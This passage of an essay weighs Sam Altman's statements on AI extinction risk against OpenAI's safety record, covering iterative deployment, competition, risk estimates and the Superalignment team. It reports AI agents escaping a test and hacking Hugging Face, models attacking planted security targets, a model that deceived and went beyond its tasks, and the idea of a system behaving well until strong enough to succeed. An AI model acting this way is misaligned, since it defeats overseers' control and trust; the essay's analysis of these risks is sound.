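The three phrases leave different impressions partly because Altman was answering different questions. Fridman had just described a man who thinks AI will likely kill everyone. A listener might have expected a chief executive to dismiss this view, so "some chance" sounded like a concession. The TMZ reporter asked how likely the disaster was, and "very low" sounded reassuring. "Non-zero" is the least informative of the three, since the chance of an asteroid killing everyone tomorrow is also non-zero. But people rarely call a risk non-zero if they consider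 it negligible, so the phrase sounds more alarming than its literal meaning.

The outcomes differ too. If everyone dies, civilisation ends as well, so the chance of the second can't be smaller than the chance of the first:

P(civilisation ends) = P(everyone dies) + P(civilisation ends but some people survive)

Using invented figures of 0.5% and 4% on the right gives a total of 4.5%. So Altman could have called extinction very unlikely in July and still have had a much larger figure in mind when he spoke of civilisation in October.

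He also gave no time period in either case. A risk of 0.1% a year sounds very low, but if it stays the same for 50 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. One person could take "very low" to mean 0.1% over the next year and another could take it to mean 0.1% over the next 50 years, in which case the 50-year risks they imagine would differ by a factor of nearly 50.

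## Whether admitting the risk is consistent with building the technology

All of Altman's phrases, from "some chance" to "very low", are compatible with building AI, because people often have good reason to do things that might end badly. A surgeon can admit that an operation may kill the patient and still be right to operate. Whether Altman is right to build AI depends on whether OpenAI can find and fix its mistakes in time, whether the world would be safer without OpenAI, and how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. He told Fridman that people who ignore the danger will not put enough effort into solving it, and OpenAI's later conduct is a test of whether acknowledging the danger leads to more effort.

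### Can iteration work?

Altman's answer to the danger was iterative deployment. In The Atlantic's 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he does not regret releasing ChatGPT and considers the release a public service, since OpenAI could have kept building in private.

For iteration to work, a failure has to be visible, someone has to survive it with the power to correct it, and the lesson has to apply to the next system. These conditions mostly hold for chatbots, but Yudkowsky denies that they will hold for a superintelligence. In his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published four days after Altman's interview appeared, he wrote that humanity would not learn from the mistake and try again, "because we are all gone". He considered getting something right on the "first really critical try" an extraordinary demand in any science.

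The word "critical" limits Yudkowsky's claim to the first system strong enough to kill everyone. Developers can run any number of trials on weaker systems before then, but whatever people know about alignment by that point will have come from those weaker systems. According to Summify's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-made summary of his appearance on the next episode of Fridman's podcast, he doubted that they would teach enough, because a strong system could be fundamentally different and might deceive people. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he applies this to human feedback, arguing that rewarding a system when people approve of its output does not produce good intentions that last once it is smarter than its trainers.

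According to Spoken Goods' *Modern Wisdom*, a summary of a later interview, he contrasted AI with early aviation, where inventors crashed and others tried again. Altman's own comparison with aviation suits hacks and scams but not extinction, because aircraft became safe largely through crash investigations.

The best defence of Altman is that progress may be gradual. Each system would then be only a little stronger than one people had already tested, so the lessons from those tests would only need to hold for a slightly stronger system. A system with bad goals might also try something harmful while it was still too weak to succeed, which would warn people. But a system clever enough to foresee that failure would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. If it did, a small increase in capability could bring a large change in behaviour.

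One such warning came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been running and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, while the newer model, Astra, never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%. This is how iteration is supposed to work, though all the figures are OpenAI's own.

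The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did less well. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI caught this before release, which counts in Altman's favour. But four weeks earlier the company had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so the improvement did not reliably carry over even to a closely related model.

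Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose OpenAI ran 300 trials of a model that attempts something harmful in 0.1% of tasks (both numbers are invented). The chance of seeing no attempts would be 0.999^300, or about 74%. If people then gave the model a million similar tasks, it would make about 1,000 attempts. A company can recover from that if each attempt is a minor hack, but not if one of them could kill everyone.

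None of this evidence comes from a system that could cause extinction, so it can't show whether the lessons will apply to one that could. Iteration seems a reasonable way to make present systems safer, but a poor reason for confidence about the first critical try. Altman may have come to think something similar. He told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning good evidence that people can control and monitor the model and that it does what they intend. This is stricter than iteration because it requires the evidence before the model is trained or deployed.

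### Would others build it anyway?

If OpenAI closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on. A defender of the company can therefore argue that the world is better off with a careful developer among the leaders, able to study the strongest models and influence the rules. Altman also sees danger in holding back. According to Zhao, he said that releasing nothing leads to concentrated power, and that OpenAI takes a pragmatic middle path between two catastrophes. Stanciuc reports that he told Politico he understood why some people want a single lab to hold the technology and share out the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

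The usual reply is that each new entrant speeds up the race by attracting investment, giving rivals a product to beat and training people who may go on to start their own companies. OpenAI's history fits this well. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos critical of Altman by colleagues including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left and founded AI companies. If they thought they would be more careful than Altman, they could justify taking part with the same argument OpenAI uses. Any company that thinks itself more careful than the rest can use that argument, so it can't be a good guide to how many companies there should be.

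Some invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Say the risk of catastrophe is 10% if OpenAI stays out. If it takes part, it has a 30% chance of being first to superintelligence, and its care cuts the risk in that case to 6%. In the other 70% of cases someone else is first, after a faster race that has raised the risk to 12%:

Risk with OpenAI = 0.30 × 6% + 0.70 × 12% = 10.2%

OpenAI's participation then makes things slightly worse. If the faster race raises the risk only to 11%, the total is 9.5% and participation helps. Nobody knows these quantities to within one percentage point, so the argument from competition is much weaker than its proponents usually make it sound.

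The argument also depends on OpenAI being careful. Jacob Coxon thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is. His resignation post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, accuses both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". OpenAI moved quickly in September 2026. It released Astra on 3 September, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have surpassed Anthropic's best models. It released two more models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, a pace that Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

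At best, competition justifies taking part. It doesn't require a company to go as fast as it can, and a developer might keep most of its influence while staying a few months behind the leader. Every company that accepts the argument from competition also has a strong reason to want an agreement that binds the others. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their most powerful models, and Altman backed him the same day. Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Amodei's limits depend on the whole industry and not on Anthropic acting alone.

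Supporting a slowdown while continuing to build the technology is not hypocritical by itself. A person can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. But supporting a slowdown requires very little until there is an agreement to obey. Altman seems aware of this. According to Zhao, he called the safety pact that the Trump administration had arranged a good start with some social force but no real power.

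### How large a chance is tolerable?

Altman has never published an estimate, but several people close to the technology have. Shontell puts Elon Musk's p(doom) at 10% to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%, without saying what counts as doom or by when. According to Tom's Hardware, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

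Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes two estimates from a talk Christiano gave in November 2026. Christiano expected "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage.

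Wilkins conflates the two and describes a coin toss over the next year or so. Christiano gave no timeframe for the coin flip, which applies only to the fastest course.

For comparison, The New Atlantis cites a 2022 survey of experts in which the median answer was 10%.

| Source of estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 10–20% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
| Amodei | 10–25% | "Doom", undefined | None given |
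| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano | About 50%, if development is as fast as possible | AI takeover | None given |
| Christiano | About 20% | Death, enslavement or serious disruption of normal life | One year |
| Median expert, 2022 | 10% | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, through loss of control | None given |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake because Hubinger's covers only extinction, while Christiano's 20% includes disruption that most people might survive. Christiano could therefore put the chance of extinction well below 20%. Still, Altman has called even a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, and Christiano, who sits on the board above him, thinks there is a 20% chance of something terrible within a year. Altman's "very low", from July, is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the two men disagree a great deal or most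 of Christiano's 20% covers outcomes other than extinction.

Wilkins thinks Christiano's seat on the board undermines the warning, but the risk might equally be why he took the seat. Umoh describes the choice in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, as "exit" (leaving an institution that has gone wrong) or "voice" (staying to change it). Voice makes sense for someone who can vote on what the company does, though it becomes harder to defend the longer nothing changes.

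Much smaller risks than these would still be enormous. As a worked example, take a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. It is an average weighted by probability, since in this example either nobody dies or everyone does. At 0.1%, which many people would call "very low", the average is still 8 million deaths. These figures leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Including them gives a far larger number, though philosophers disagree about whether to count them.

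Someone can accept that the risk is real and still think, on expected deaths alone, that building AI is right. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it 14 years sooner would save 84 million lives, slightly more than the expected deaths at a 1% risk. But building AI now should also be compared with building it later and more safely. If waiting five years cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent 40 million expected deaths and cause 30 million by delaying cures, so waiting would be better.

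Even if the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms, that would not settle who may take the risk. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people whom an AI company puts at risk. Yudkowsky made this point at the end of his TIME essay, writing that the dead would include children "who did not choose this". The people deciding also stand to gain more than most from success, and they estimate the risk themselves.

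Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because then nobody could build a power station or drive a car. People who die of diseases that AI might have cured didn't consent to a delay either. Societies usually handle risks imposed without consent through laws, regulators and compensation for victims. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so more depends on laws and regulators. Zhao reports that Altman thinks politics, not technology companies alone, should set the limit of acceptable risk. By that standard, his opinion that the odds are very low doesn't entitle OpenAI to run the risk. But until governments set a limit, OpenAI in practice decides for everyone each time it trains a stronger model.

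### Did acknowledging the danger lead to more effort?

In July 2023, less than four months after the interview, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company conceded that it had no way of stopping such a system from going rogue. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing power used to train and run AI). This looked like the sort of effort Altman had said would follow from taking the danger seriously.

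The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never got close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

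The pledge was too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not technically broken its promise by May 2024, but it had disbanded the team that was supposed to receive the compute. The pledge was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

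Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike criticised OpenAI under his own name, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The evidence that the company underfunded the team is strong, though no outsider has seen the accounts.

OpenAI's defence was that it had changed its method. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, much as Altman had told Fridman. They put less weight on theoretical work about future systems. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in moving the researchers into the wider research division, but granted that critics had good reason for doubt. The new structure might well have produced better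 research on current models, but it did not replace the promised compute, and it put less emphasis on the systems Yudkowsky had warned about.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is better. After the Hugging Face breach it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, by its own account, and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August. In early August the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" ability in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of such concerns. Altman said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that getting safety right was "more important than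 any company's momentum".

OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough, and released the model less than four weeks after that first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Outsiders could see the release date and try the finished product, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of which training runs it had stopped and for how long.

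OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar reports that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so it doesn't look like a bid for publicity. But a model that deceives its users and ignores instructions is also a bad product, and a company unconcerned about extinction might have held it back too. OpenAI would face a harder test if its safety team distrusted a model that customers loved.

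The postponed share offering is more ambiguous. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, quote Altman as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company". Staying private spares OpenAI some pressure from shareholders. It also lets the company avoid the detailed disclosures that a listed company has to make, which would have helped outsiders check its claims. Only OpenAI knows how far safety was the reason for the delay.

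Altman also promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. This could matter more than the delay to the offering, because outsiders could then check what the company now reports about itself. The Superalignment pledge and the memos Semafor describes are both reasons to wait for the testers' own accounts before giving OpenAI credit for this promise. The memos allege a series of deceptions by Altman, though two of the people behind them now run rival companies.

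The timing suggests that the breach changed OpenAI's behaviour more than Altman's acknowledgement of the risk did. He had been warning about extinction since 2015, yet the company left the team it had set up to prevent it badly short of resources. The pauses in training that OpenAI has described in detail came after its agents had broken into another company. Altman told Fortune that this breach was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. He has said that there were earlier pauses that drew little attention, but outsiders can't check them. If OpenAI mainly responds to accidents, iteration may work well for as long as the accidents are survivable.
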